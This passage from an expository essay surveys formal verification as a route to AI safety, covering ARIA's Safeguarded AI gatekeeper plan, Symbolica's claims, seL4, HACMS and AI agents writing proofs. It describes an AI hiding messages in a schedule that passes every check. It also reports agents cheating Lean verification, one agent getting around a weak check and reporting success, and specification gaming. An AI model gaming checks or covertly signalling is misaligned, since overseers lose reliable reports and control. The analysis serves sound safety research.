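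Dalrymple and colleagues show how an imperfect model weakens a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the model of the store is wrong in one hour out of 10,000, the formula guarantees only a 0.42 probability of success over a year of 8,760 hours. The true probability may be much higher, since most errors would happen when the store is cold enough to tolerate them, but the proof does not establish that.

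Dickson's most striking example is DNA synthesis machines, which some researchers want to come with a proof that they cannot produce harmful sequences. Dickson believes this would require simulating a virus inside a whole human body for years, whereas the best simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A commenter on Dickson's post objects that the actual proposal was only to prove that a machine cannot make certain known pathogens. Ammann goes further and argues that one could guarantee a virus cannot infect people by checking whether any of its proteins can get it through the membrane of a human cell, and rejecting every virus that has such a protein. She accepts that this check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

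Ammann's approach replaces an impossible simulation with many smaller calculations, though she says it is still beyond current capabilities. It covers only infection, however. Dickson also mentions sequences that someone inserts into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. These do not need viral proteins to get in, so even a sound model of infection would leave people exposed to them.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, makes the same criticism more generally in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). In his view, a world model only moves the problem, because one then has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. He also thinks even a small language model has far too many weights to verify. A gatekeeper avoids this second difficulty by checking actions, but the difficulty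 remains for systems that contain neural controllers, for which ARIA also wants guarantees.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but a formal model may not be the best way to examine those assumptions in every field. They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because a dangerous plan needs only one route that works, while a safety guarantee has to cover every route to harm. The knowledge in an AI system's weights may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

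### Whether the specification can be good enough

The specification of the vaccine store lacks a lower temperature limit, which is a serious omission because freezing ruins many vaccines. If electricity is cheap at night, the AI system could save money by cooling the store to −10 degrees before dawn and leaving the cooling off all day. The gatekeeper would approve every step, since the temperature would never exceed 8 degrees. Adding a lower limit of 2 degrees would prevent this, but somebody has to think of it, and the backup controller must then be able to keep the temperature within both limits.

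Dalrymple and colleagues call this danger Goodhart's law. A measure that normally tracks what we want may stop doing so once a system optimises for it. They consider specifications routine for aircraft controllers and similar machines, but see no easy way to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases.

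Ammann agrees that guaranteed safe AI is not promising for chatbots. She considers it suitable for fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do. She hopes to reach many fields by building many narrow applications. Within such a field, AI tools could look for surprising behaviour that a draft specification permits, and might well have found the frozen vaccines.

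An AI system could also hide information in an answer that passes every check. There are 2²⁴ possible schedules for turning the cooling on or off in each of 24 hours. If all of them met the specification, the system could secretly send 24 bits a day through its choice of schedule. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, for instance the cheapest schedule under a fixed rule for ties. The system could then choose only between giving that answer and withholding it, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter on Ammann's reply asks how much economically valuable work has provably unique answers, and how anyone could produce a sound model of human psychology or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. Ammann's limits on the framework's scope avoid these questions for a power grid, but leave open how to protect the people who read an AI system's answers.

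### The change of course

In November 2025, ARIA stopped the competition for the £18 million shortly before applications closed. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI companies had progressed faster than he expected. He now thought that their general models would soon acquire most of the abilities he had wanted a dedicated team to develop, and that he would probably choose none of the applicants. The money, nearly a third of the programme's budget, went to the software and languages.

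ARIA then changed the applications as well, dropping a planned second round of funding for uses in physical systems and moving its focus to cybersecurity, though existing projects continued. ARIA explains that the original plan relied on the possibility that dangerous AI models would not become openly available, and that events had refuted this. A gatekeeper does not protect against an attacker who uses the same model without one, but making the attacker's targets harder to break into helps in either case. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

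Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director. The new thesis of May 2026 acknowledges that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA now wants large groups of AI agents to write software and models together with machine-checked proofs. The agents would work on a shared database that accepts a new theorem only with a valid proof. They could also train neural networks to act as certificates, such as Lyapunov functions, since checking a certificate is much easier than finding one. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, because an error there could make a valid proof worthless.

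The critics have less to object to in this plan. Hatfield-Dodds said in 2024 that he was broadly in favour of using AI to produce formally verified software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Software is also much easier to model than a supply chain. But the original plan was to guarantee what an AI system does in the world. Verifying a firewall would instead guarantee the behaviour of a program that an AI system helped to write, so the original hypothesis about gatekeepers remains largely untested.

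ARIA still describes its "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" as a bet, and the move to cybersecurity may delay testing it. Engineers have already verified operating system kernels without much category theory, and ARIA cites the US programme HACMS as evidence that verified software can withstand skilled attackers. If AI agents now verify larger programs, the reason could be their skill at writing proofs rather than the categorical language. To learn whether that language helps, ARIA would need to compare teams that use it with teams that use existing proof assistants, or show a system whose parts come from several modelling traditions and would be hard to verify together without it.

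### What the programme has produced

By August 2026, ARIA listed 15 of the 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed, though the closed projects did not necessarily fail. The published results include the composition rules of Capucci and Myers. The new thesis cites these rules and the modelling tool CatColab, neither of which is a guarantee about a deployed system.

Of the applications, SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains led by the start-up HASH, has the most detailed public account. According to ARIA, the team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and was working with industrial partners to build and test AI products. Because the interviews concern how supply chains actually operate, this is progress on the part that critics call the hardest, though it is not yet a guarantee.

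The work on cybersecurity is at an earlier stage. In May 2026 ARIA invited proposals from "blue teams", which would build verified components, and a "red team", which would attack them. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each blue team and £2 million to £3 million for the red team. Another call for blue teams, with eight-week work cycles, opened in September. Innovate UK Business Connect lists a deadline of 31 October and a decision date of 30 November, so ARIA was still recruiting in early October.

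ARIA wants these teams to build production-quality components, with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties and a clear statement of the attacks the proofs cover. The red team should provide evidence about what the proofs leave out, such as attacks missing from the threat model. Neither the thesis nor ARIA's programme pages name a deployed system with a guarantee from the programme. The programme has more than a year left, so this does not show that the approach has failed, but supporters cannot yet cite Safeguarded AI as evidence that categorical methods make real systems safer.

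### Symbolica's path to categorical deep learning

George Morgan, a former Tesla engineer, founded Symbolica in 2022. In *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists*, Baez (2024) reported that the investor Vinod Khosla had given Morgan $2 million to prove that category theory could improve machine learning. Bruno Gavranović and Paul Lessard, who then led research at the company, corrected this account in a comment on the post.

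According to them, Symbolica originally aimed to do symbolic reasoning by hypergraph rewriting. A hypergraph is a graph in which one edge can join more than two nodes. For example, an edge could join Alice, Bob and a book to record that Alice gave Bob the book. A rewriting rule replaces one pattern of edges with another. It could replace that edge with one recording that Bob owns the book. Symbolica hoped such rules would make learning more efficient, but the approach proved unviable.

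Around November 2023, after Gavranović had finished his doctoral thesis, Symbolica turned to categorical deep learning, which describes network layers as homomorphisms of algebras and recurrent networks as folds. Gavranović and Lessard wrote that this approach would push models to find more robust patterns and would make the models interpretable and verifiable. They added that a separate engineering team had built a text model that did not generate its output one token at a time. Investors took both developments as good signs, and the company raised $31 million.

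A commenter on Baez's post later asked which concrete machine learning problems category theory was solving. Baez replied in June 2025 that he thought category theory was better at solving abstract problems.

### Agentica and the claim of provable invariants

Symbolica's current product, Agentica, is a framework for building AI agents. It does not contain a new kind of neural network. A developer connects it to a language model from another company, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus or OpenAI's GPT, and the model works by writing and running Python code. The Python session stays open, so the model can store results and use them later. The model can also call other agents to work on parts of a problem, giving each only the data it needs.

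On its home page, *Intelligence, Redefined*, Symbolica still claims that its models offer "provable invariants of model behavior under all conditions". An invariant is a property that stays true whatever happens, such as a certified Moore machine remaining in its safe states. The page connects Agentica with category theory through types and composition, which it calls two of the theory's fundamental building blocks. Both are central to category theory, but every programming language lets people compose functions, and many check types. Gavranović and Lessard's comment predates Agentica's published results by almost two years, so it does not support a larger role for category theory in Agentica.

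Types do provide a modest invariant. If one agent must return a list of numbers and the next agent takes such a list, Agentica can reject any other output before it reaches the second agent. This works for any language model, and it is compositional, since a chain of agents with matching types never passes on data of the wrong form. But the guarantee covers only the form. Symbolica's agent for the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, for example, must return two pieces of text, a program and an explanation, and an incorrect program or an empty piece of text would still have the right type.

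ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few examples of an input grid and its output grid, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) compares language models with and without Agentica on 120 public puzzles.

| Model | Score alone | Cost per puzzle | Score with Agentica | Cost per puzzle |
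|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.0% | $3.81 | 85.3% | $6.94 |
| GPT 5.2 | 59.8% | $2.05 | 70.3% | $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | $1.37 | 49.6% | $10.40 |

Agentica improved the scores of all three models. The gain for GPT 5.2 is larger than it looks, because its score without Agentica covers only 107 of the 120 puzzles. On all 120, that score was 53.3 per cent. But the agents cost more to run, nearly eight times as much for Opus 4.5, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation.

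Most of the gain for GPT 5.2 seems to come from letting the model write and test code, which had already been a successful approach to these puzzles. Symbolica compares its 70.3 per cent with the 68.3 per cent of another team, whose system let the model run Python code in an open session but not call further agents. The difference is about two puzzles out of 120. Symbolica explains its framework's design without mentioning category theory.

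### The result on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. The player must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score also depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. On 25 March 2026, the day the benchmark appeared, Symbolica published *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which reports a score of 36.08 per cent on the 25 public games for Opus 4.6 with Agentica. The system passed 113 of 182 levels and finished seven games, at a total cost of $1,005. Its scores on individual games ranged from 0.2 to 97.6 per cent. Opus 4.6 without Agentica scored 0.25 per cent and cost $8,900.

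Symbolica describes the score as unverified. A more basic objection is that the comparison mixes up the model and the harness, the program around the model. A low score for the bare model shows how little it can work out without help, while a high score with a harness may reflect what the harness's programmers already knew about the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes, for example, the organisation's own "Human Intelligence Harness", whose programmers built in as much human intelligence as they could. It scored 95.3 per cent on the public games.

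This does not show that Symbolica did the same. It published its code and says it wants a method that is not specific to one field. It also probably had little time to adapt its program to the games, since it published on the first day. But only a test on games the developers have never seen could show whether it did, and ARC Prize does not verify community results on ARC-AGI-3.

Other teams soon reported much higher scores on the public games. By July 2026, the leaderboard included scores of 99.0 per cent for $400, 99.9 per cent for $654, and 100 per cent for $2,986. These scores are also self-reported, and newer language models may account for part of the improvement. All three systems form and test explicit hypotheses about a game's rules, and two write the rules as an executable world model in Python. The descriptions on the leaderboard do not mention category theory. The world models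 have no proofs either. An agent tests its model against what has happened in the game so far and revises it when a prediction fails, which is good enough for a game because a wrong prediction only adds a few moves.

None of Symbolica's results bears on its claim of provable invariants. The benchmarks measure how often an agent succeeds, and the agents use models whose architectures other companies designed. To support the claim, Symbolica would have to publish a model of its own, state an invariant exactly, and prove that the model satisfies it for every input. Equivariant layers show that such proofs are possible for some properties. Symbolica promises them for reasoning in general, and the difficult part is finding an invariant that excludes wrong answers as well as badly formed ones.

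## Verified software and AI guarantees obtained without category theory

Engineers proved strong guarantees for real software before applied category theory became its own field. The best-known examples are the operating system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert. Researchers can now prove some properties of neural networks, and AI agents have begun to write the proofs.

### The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler

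seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that must run with full privileges. A team at the Australian research group Data61 proved in Isabelle that the kernel's C code does only what a formal specification allows, which excludes buffer overflows and similar errors. The team also proved that the kernel enforces access rights, that it can stop programs in separate partitions from influencing one another, and that the compiled binary behaves like the C code. Xavier Leroy, at the French institute INRIA, wrote CompCert and proved in Rocq that the assembly code it produces does only what the C source allows.

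Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, collect the costs of these and other verified systems.

| System | Code | Proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 lines | 480,000 lines | 13 person-years |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 lines, with proof | included | 3 person-years |
| certiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 lines | 18,500 lines | 1 person-year |

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took two person-years, and the proof took 11. The team spent another nine on tools. The kernel is fast enough for industry. Passing a standard message takes 227 processor cycles, against 206 for a comparable unverified kernel. Programs compiled with CompCert run about 12 per cent slower than those compiled with the standard compiler, gcc, at its second optimisation level.

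Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why seL4 took so much more work than CompCert. The first is that a correct kernel takes a long definition, while a correct compiler can be defined in a sentence. The second is that the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another, while a compiler divides into passes that can be verified one at a time. The figures for certiKOS fit this explanation. Ronghui Gu and colleagues built it as a stack of layers, and it needed about 9 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 48 for seL4. But some of the difference probably comes from what certiKOS, a research prototype, left out.

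Neither seL4 nor CompCert needed category theory, though both projects borrowed monads from functional programming. The seL4 specifications use a monad to chain steps that change the state and may have several outcomes. CompCert uses a monad like Maybe, but with an error message in place of "nothing". The proofs rely on the basic laws of these particular monads, not on any general theory. CompCert's main argument is that if every compiler pass preserves a program's behaviour, so does the whole chain of passes, and one can prove this directly.

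Both guarantees depend on their assumptions. John Regehr and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and had reported 325 bugs by 2011, a few of them in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part of the compiler that Leroy had not verified and in the model of the hardware. The testers spent about six years of processor time on the verified part and found none of the errors they had found in every other compiler.

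### HACMS and its red team

The US defence research agency DARPA tested verified software on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. It first gave a red team of professional attackers six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The attackers took over a quadcopter in flight.

Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They wrote much of it in Ivory, a restricted language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the software discards every malformed or unauthenticated message, and that every valid message it receives eventually affects the motor controller. Capucci and Myers's safety certificates cannot yet express this last kind of requirement. The project also had AGREE, a tool for assume-guarantee reasoning in which engineers attach assumptions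 and guarantees to the components of an architecture diagram. The red team spent another six weeks with the new source code and did not break in.

In the next, harder test, the researchers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions, one for critical code and one for Linux and an unverified camera application. They gave the red team administrator access to the Linux partition. The attackers destroyed the camera application in midair but could not leave their partition or disrupt the quadcopter's flight. Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two people, received similar software, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling during flight tests.

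In the last phase, the helicopter got a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides the other software if the helicopter is about to leave a permitted area. The testers loaded malware through a camera module or a dishonest mechanic, but it could not take the helicopter outside this area. The geofence plays the same role as the gatekeeper in the Safeguarded AI framework, and it would work equally well if the untrusted software were a neural network.

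HACMS is the best evidence that proofs can protect a complete vehicle against attackers. However, the account comes from people who ran the programme, and the tests left out physical attacks and hardware faults. The guarantees for most of the flight software were also much weaker than those for seL4, because they ruled out memory errors but not incorrect flight behaviour.

Category theory had at most a marginal role in HACMS. The Kestrel Institute worked in the program on software for internet connections, using refinement methods like those of Specware. But the separation that stopped the red team came from seL4, and assume-guarantee contracts predate their categorical treatment.

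### Bounds for neural networks

To verify a neural network, one usually chooses a region of inputs and proves something about every output it can produce. Take a small network with the single input x, between −1 and 1, and the output

y = max(x, 0) − 2 · max(x − 0.5, 0).

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 0.6.

1. The simplest method finds a range for each neuron separately. The first term is at most 1 and the second maximum is at least 0, so y ≤ 1. This is too weak.
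2. Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. On this region max(x, 0) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and max(x − 0.5, 0) ≥ (x − 0.5)/4. Substituting both gives y ≤ 0.75, because the terms in x cancel.
3. Branch and bound splits the problem. If x ≤ 0, both maxima are 0, so y = 0. If x ≥ 0, the first is exactly x and the second is at least (x − 0.5)/2, so y ≤ 0.5. This proves the property.

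The answer improves when the parts exchange more information, as it does with the bounds that ECLipsE-Gen-Local passes between layers. The difficulty is splitting the problem into cases, because each neuron whose input could fall on either side of the corner in its activation function may double the number of cases. Fifty such neurons could give about 10¹⁵ cases. Good verifiers avoid most of them by finding tight bounds early.

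*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on an annual contest. Seven tools completed the 2025 edition, which had 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Its developers say a new technique cut the problem size and running time by more than half when they verified neural Lyapunov functions.

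The problems ranged from ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons each, to the image classifier VGG-16, which has about 138 million weights. The largest language models have thousands of times as many. The difficulty depends on the size of the input region as well as the number of weights, so there is no single size limit. A proof that tiny changes to one photograph cannot alter its label covers almost none of the images a camera might produce. The developers of NNV, one of the competing tools, added a method for larger networks and regions, but it gives only probabilistic guarantees.

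These results concern the trained network itself, unlike the theorems about world models. They can supply the statement ψ(N) in the rule for a network N inside a larger system, but that ψ makes the larger system safe still has to be proved. The results also depend on the verifier being correct. The contest awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of error was below one in 16. When tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to produce an input that demonstrated it. If every tool wrongly reported that a property was proved, Kaulen and colleagues might not have detected the error.

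### Certificates found by training

A neural network can also serve as the proof. In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues train networks to certify circuit designs. Suppose a circuit must eventually lock a door. While the door is unlocked, a counter falls by one at every tick, and the door locks when the counter reaches zero. The counter's value is a ranking function because it falls at every such tick and cannot fall forever, so the door must eventually lock. Checking this requires examining only single ticks, not whole runs.

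A complicated circuit may have no known suitable ranking function, so Giacobbe and colleagues train a small network to serve as one, using random runs until it behaves correctly on every step in the sample. They then convert its weights to a form that a solver can handle exactly, and the solver searches all possible steps for one where the function fails to fall as required. Any such step becomes a new training example, and if none exists, the network is a valid certificate regardless of how it was found.

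They tested the method on 194 hardware verification tasks. For any time limit under five hours, it completed on average 60 per cent more tasks than the academic tool ABC, 34 per cent more than nuXmv, and 11 per cent more than the best commercial tool. It was faster than that commercial tool on 75 per cent of the tasks and at least ten times as fast on 29 per cent. This is a substantial gain for a prototype, though its inventors made the comparison. The guarantee covers the hardware design, and the neural network serves only as evidence for it.

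*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) outlines how to extend this approach to random systems and to train a controller together with its certificate. The solver needs the system's full model, so a certificate for a physical system is only as reliable as that model.

### Dividing the work without category theory

Certificates can also be composed. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) studies a simulated robot that must cross a nine-room building from one corner to the opposite corner without hitting a wall, while random noise disturbs its movement. The certificate is a function V that is never negative, is at most 1 wherever the robot may start, and is at least λ at the walls. Until the robot reaches its target, the expected value of V must fall at every step.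 Under these conditions, V reaches λ with probability at most 1/λ, so the robot hits a wall with probability at most 1/λ.

Žikelić and colleagues could not certify any probability of success for a single controller trained on the whole journey. They then divided the journey into shorter tasks, allowed up to four hours for each, and found a route with three controllers whose certified success probabilities were 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 per cent. Each certificate holds for every starting point in the region where the previous controller finishes, so the probabilities multiply, and the whole journey succeeds with probability at least 33 per cent.

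Composition thus produced a guarantee where the direct method produced none, but the guarantee was weak. A 99 per cent guarantee over three equal stages would require about 99.7 per cent for each stage. The true success rate may be much higher than 33 per cent, because the bound for each stage is cautious. Another limitation is that the robot's position has only two dimensions. The stages follow one another, as in the string diagrams of Watanabe and colleagues, but the proof only multiplies probabilities.

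*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) uses a similar division for protocols in which components run at the same time. In one example, a manager coordinates several databases that must all commit a transaction or all abort it. Each database reports when it is ready, and the manager waits until all have reported before telling them to commit. The safety property is that no database has committed while another has aborted.

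This property is true, but one cannot prove it by induction as it stands. It holds in a state where one database has committed, another is still working, and the manager has not yet decided, but it fails if the working database then aborts. The protocol never reaches such a state, so the proof needs extra facts to exclude it, for instance that the manager has decided to commit whenever any database has committed. An inductive invariant is a set of facts strong enough for the induction to work, and finding one for a large protocol is hard.

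Dardik and Kang split the system into components and give each an assumption and a guarantee. Existing tools then search for an invariant of each component, and each component has fewer possible steps than the whole. Together, these local invariants form an invariant of the whole system. They applied the method to a protocol that the database company MongoDB uses and found an invariant with some human help. No existing automatic technique could handle this protocol. The proof covers a specification of the protocol, not MongoDB's code. The result clearly shows that decomposition can make a realistic problem tractable without category theory, but two case studies are too few to estimate how much it typically helps.

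### Proofs and programs written by AI agents

Until recently, people wrote most proofs about realistic software. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a general coding agent that proposes a proof, reads the exact error from the proof assistant and tries again. The agent has no special method for choosing lemmas or dividing a proof into parts, but it proved all 217 lemmas in the RustBelt safety proofs for Rust's standard libraries.

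The result is impressive because these are expert-level proofs. However, people had already defined what every Rust type means, stated the lemmas and built Iris, the logic they rest on. The original proofs have also been public for years, so a language model may have seen them in training.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. Its benchmark has 43 software projects, translated into Lean from Python and three verification languages so that no ready-made Lean proofs would be available. An agent receives the types and specifications, then writes the functions and proves that they meet every specification. The projects contain 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent completed 27 of the 43 projects. For ten projects, no agent succeeded, even when given working code and asked only for the proofs.

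The unsolved projects tend to have specifications that span several modules, such as protocol consistency. Ye and colleagues found that agents worked on each specification separately instead of building a library of reusable lemmas. When agents wrote their own code, they sometimes chose a simpler algorithm that was easier to verify. In harder projects, though, a change to one function often broke proofs elsewhere.

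The benchmark also had to guard against cheating. Lean lets a programmer define a function one way for proofs and supply different code for running it, so an agent could prove theorems about one function and execute another. Ye and colleagues use automatic rules and a language model to detect both such substitutions and new axioms that make a proof trivial.

Besides completing benchmark tasks, AI agents have built verified systems. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security software that agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proofs. The software runs without an operating system. The proofs rule out memory errors and run-time faults and show that the code matches a mathematical model of its function. Much of the work was writing contracts and invariants and finding out why proofs failed.

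These results do not yet establish how much cheaper verified software has become. The effort behind seL4 can be counted in person-years, but a comparable figure for agents would have to include computing costs, failed attempts and the time people spend on specifications.

### Proofs of the wrong specification

Some defects in the SPARK software survived verification. One post-quantum encryption function was correct for only one of the standard's parameter sets. In another program, the cryptographic key derivation had parts in the wrong order but still passed every check. Swapping two inputs of the same type, for example, causes no memory error and produces a key of the right length. As *The Prover Is the Judge* puts it, "The proof was correct, but the relevant property had never been specified." In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

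*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a flawed specification that human experts rated as strong. GPT-4 wrote it for a program that returns the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade duplicates. It has the same gap as the sorting specification described earlier, because a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it.

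Testing the specification on examples can catch this mistake before anyone writes the program. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3. A specification should accept this answer and reject altered versions of it, such as the empty list. The faulty specification accepts both. Automated tests of this kind found three wrongly rated specifications and two inconsistent ones that human reviewers had overlooked. The tests still require someone to know the right answer to each example.

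Short examples also help people express what they want. In a study with 15 professional developers, the TiCoder system showed them examples on which candidate programs gave different results and asked which results were right. Lahiri reports that the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. The study was small and used benchmark problems.

Vero lets an agent submit a proof that no program can meet a specification. These proofs exposed several errors that manual review had missed. They cannot reveal that a specification is too weak, because a weak specification is easy to meet. For instance, one of Vero's specifications requires a new bank account to start with a balance of zero. Taken alone, it would allow the program to delete all other accounts.

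### Whether cheap proofs reduce the need for structure

If machines can find proofs easily, elaborate mathematical structure may no longer be worth the effort. People divide proofs into modules and layers partly because they cannot manage half a million lines of proof otherwise. A proof assistant checks a long and ugly proof as reliably as an elegant one. For the coupled components with gains 0.6 and −0.6, an agent could search for the disc directly and prove the pair safe, whereas the composition rule gives no certificate. The agent's success with RustBelt also supports this view, since it required no special strategy for proof search.

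The failures in Vero suggest the opposite. Agents did worst where a proof had to connect many modules, which is where good lemmas and clear boundaries help most. ARIA notes that verification effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, and hopes AI tools will change this. RustBelt is also less clear-cut than it first appears, because Iris and the 217 lemmas already provided the structure, and Iris was built partly using category theory.

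The need for people to audit what a machine has proved is another argument for structure, but a limited one. In a finished proof, a reader can ignore the contracts between internal components and study only the final theorem and the definitions and assumptions it uses, so a structured proof leaves as much to read as an unstructured one. Structure helps when the theorem itself is long, as it is for seL4, or when it depends on a world model that no single person understands. For a hospital's power supply, one expert could check the model of the generator and another the model of demand from the wards. A composition rule would then establish what the two models imply for the whole system.

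Even so, the structure does not have to be categorical. AGREE and the method of Dardik and Kang already provide contracts for components described in a single modelling language. ARIA's argument for a common categorical language is reasonable for systems that mix several modelling traditions, but weak for an encryption library.

An experiment could help decide between these views. The same agents, with the same computing budget, would verify systems of increasing size in three versions: one with only the final specification, one with ordinary contracts between the parts, and one with a categorical framework. If the computation needed per line of code stayed level in the first version, agents would not need people to supply structure. If it rose steeply in the first version but not in the second, contracts would be worth writing, and category theory would be worth adding only if the third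 version did better still. The experimenters should also replace a component after each proof and measure the computation needed to repair the proof. To test the benefit for auditors, they could hide errors in the assumptions, such as a missing lower temperature limit, and count how many of the errors people find in each version.
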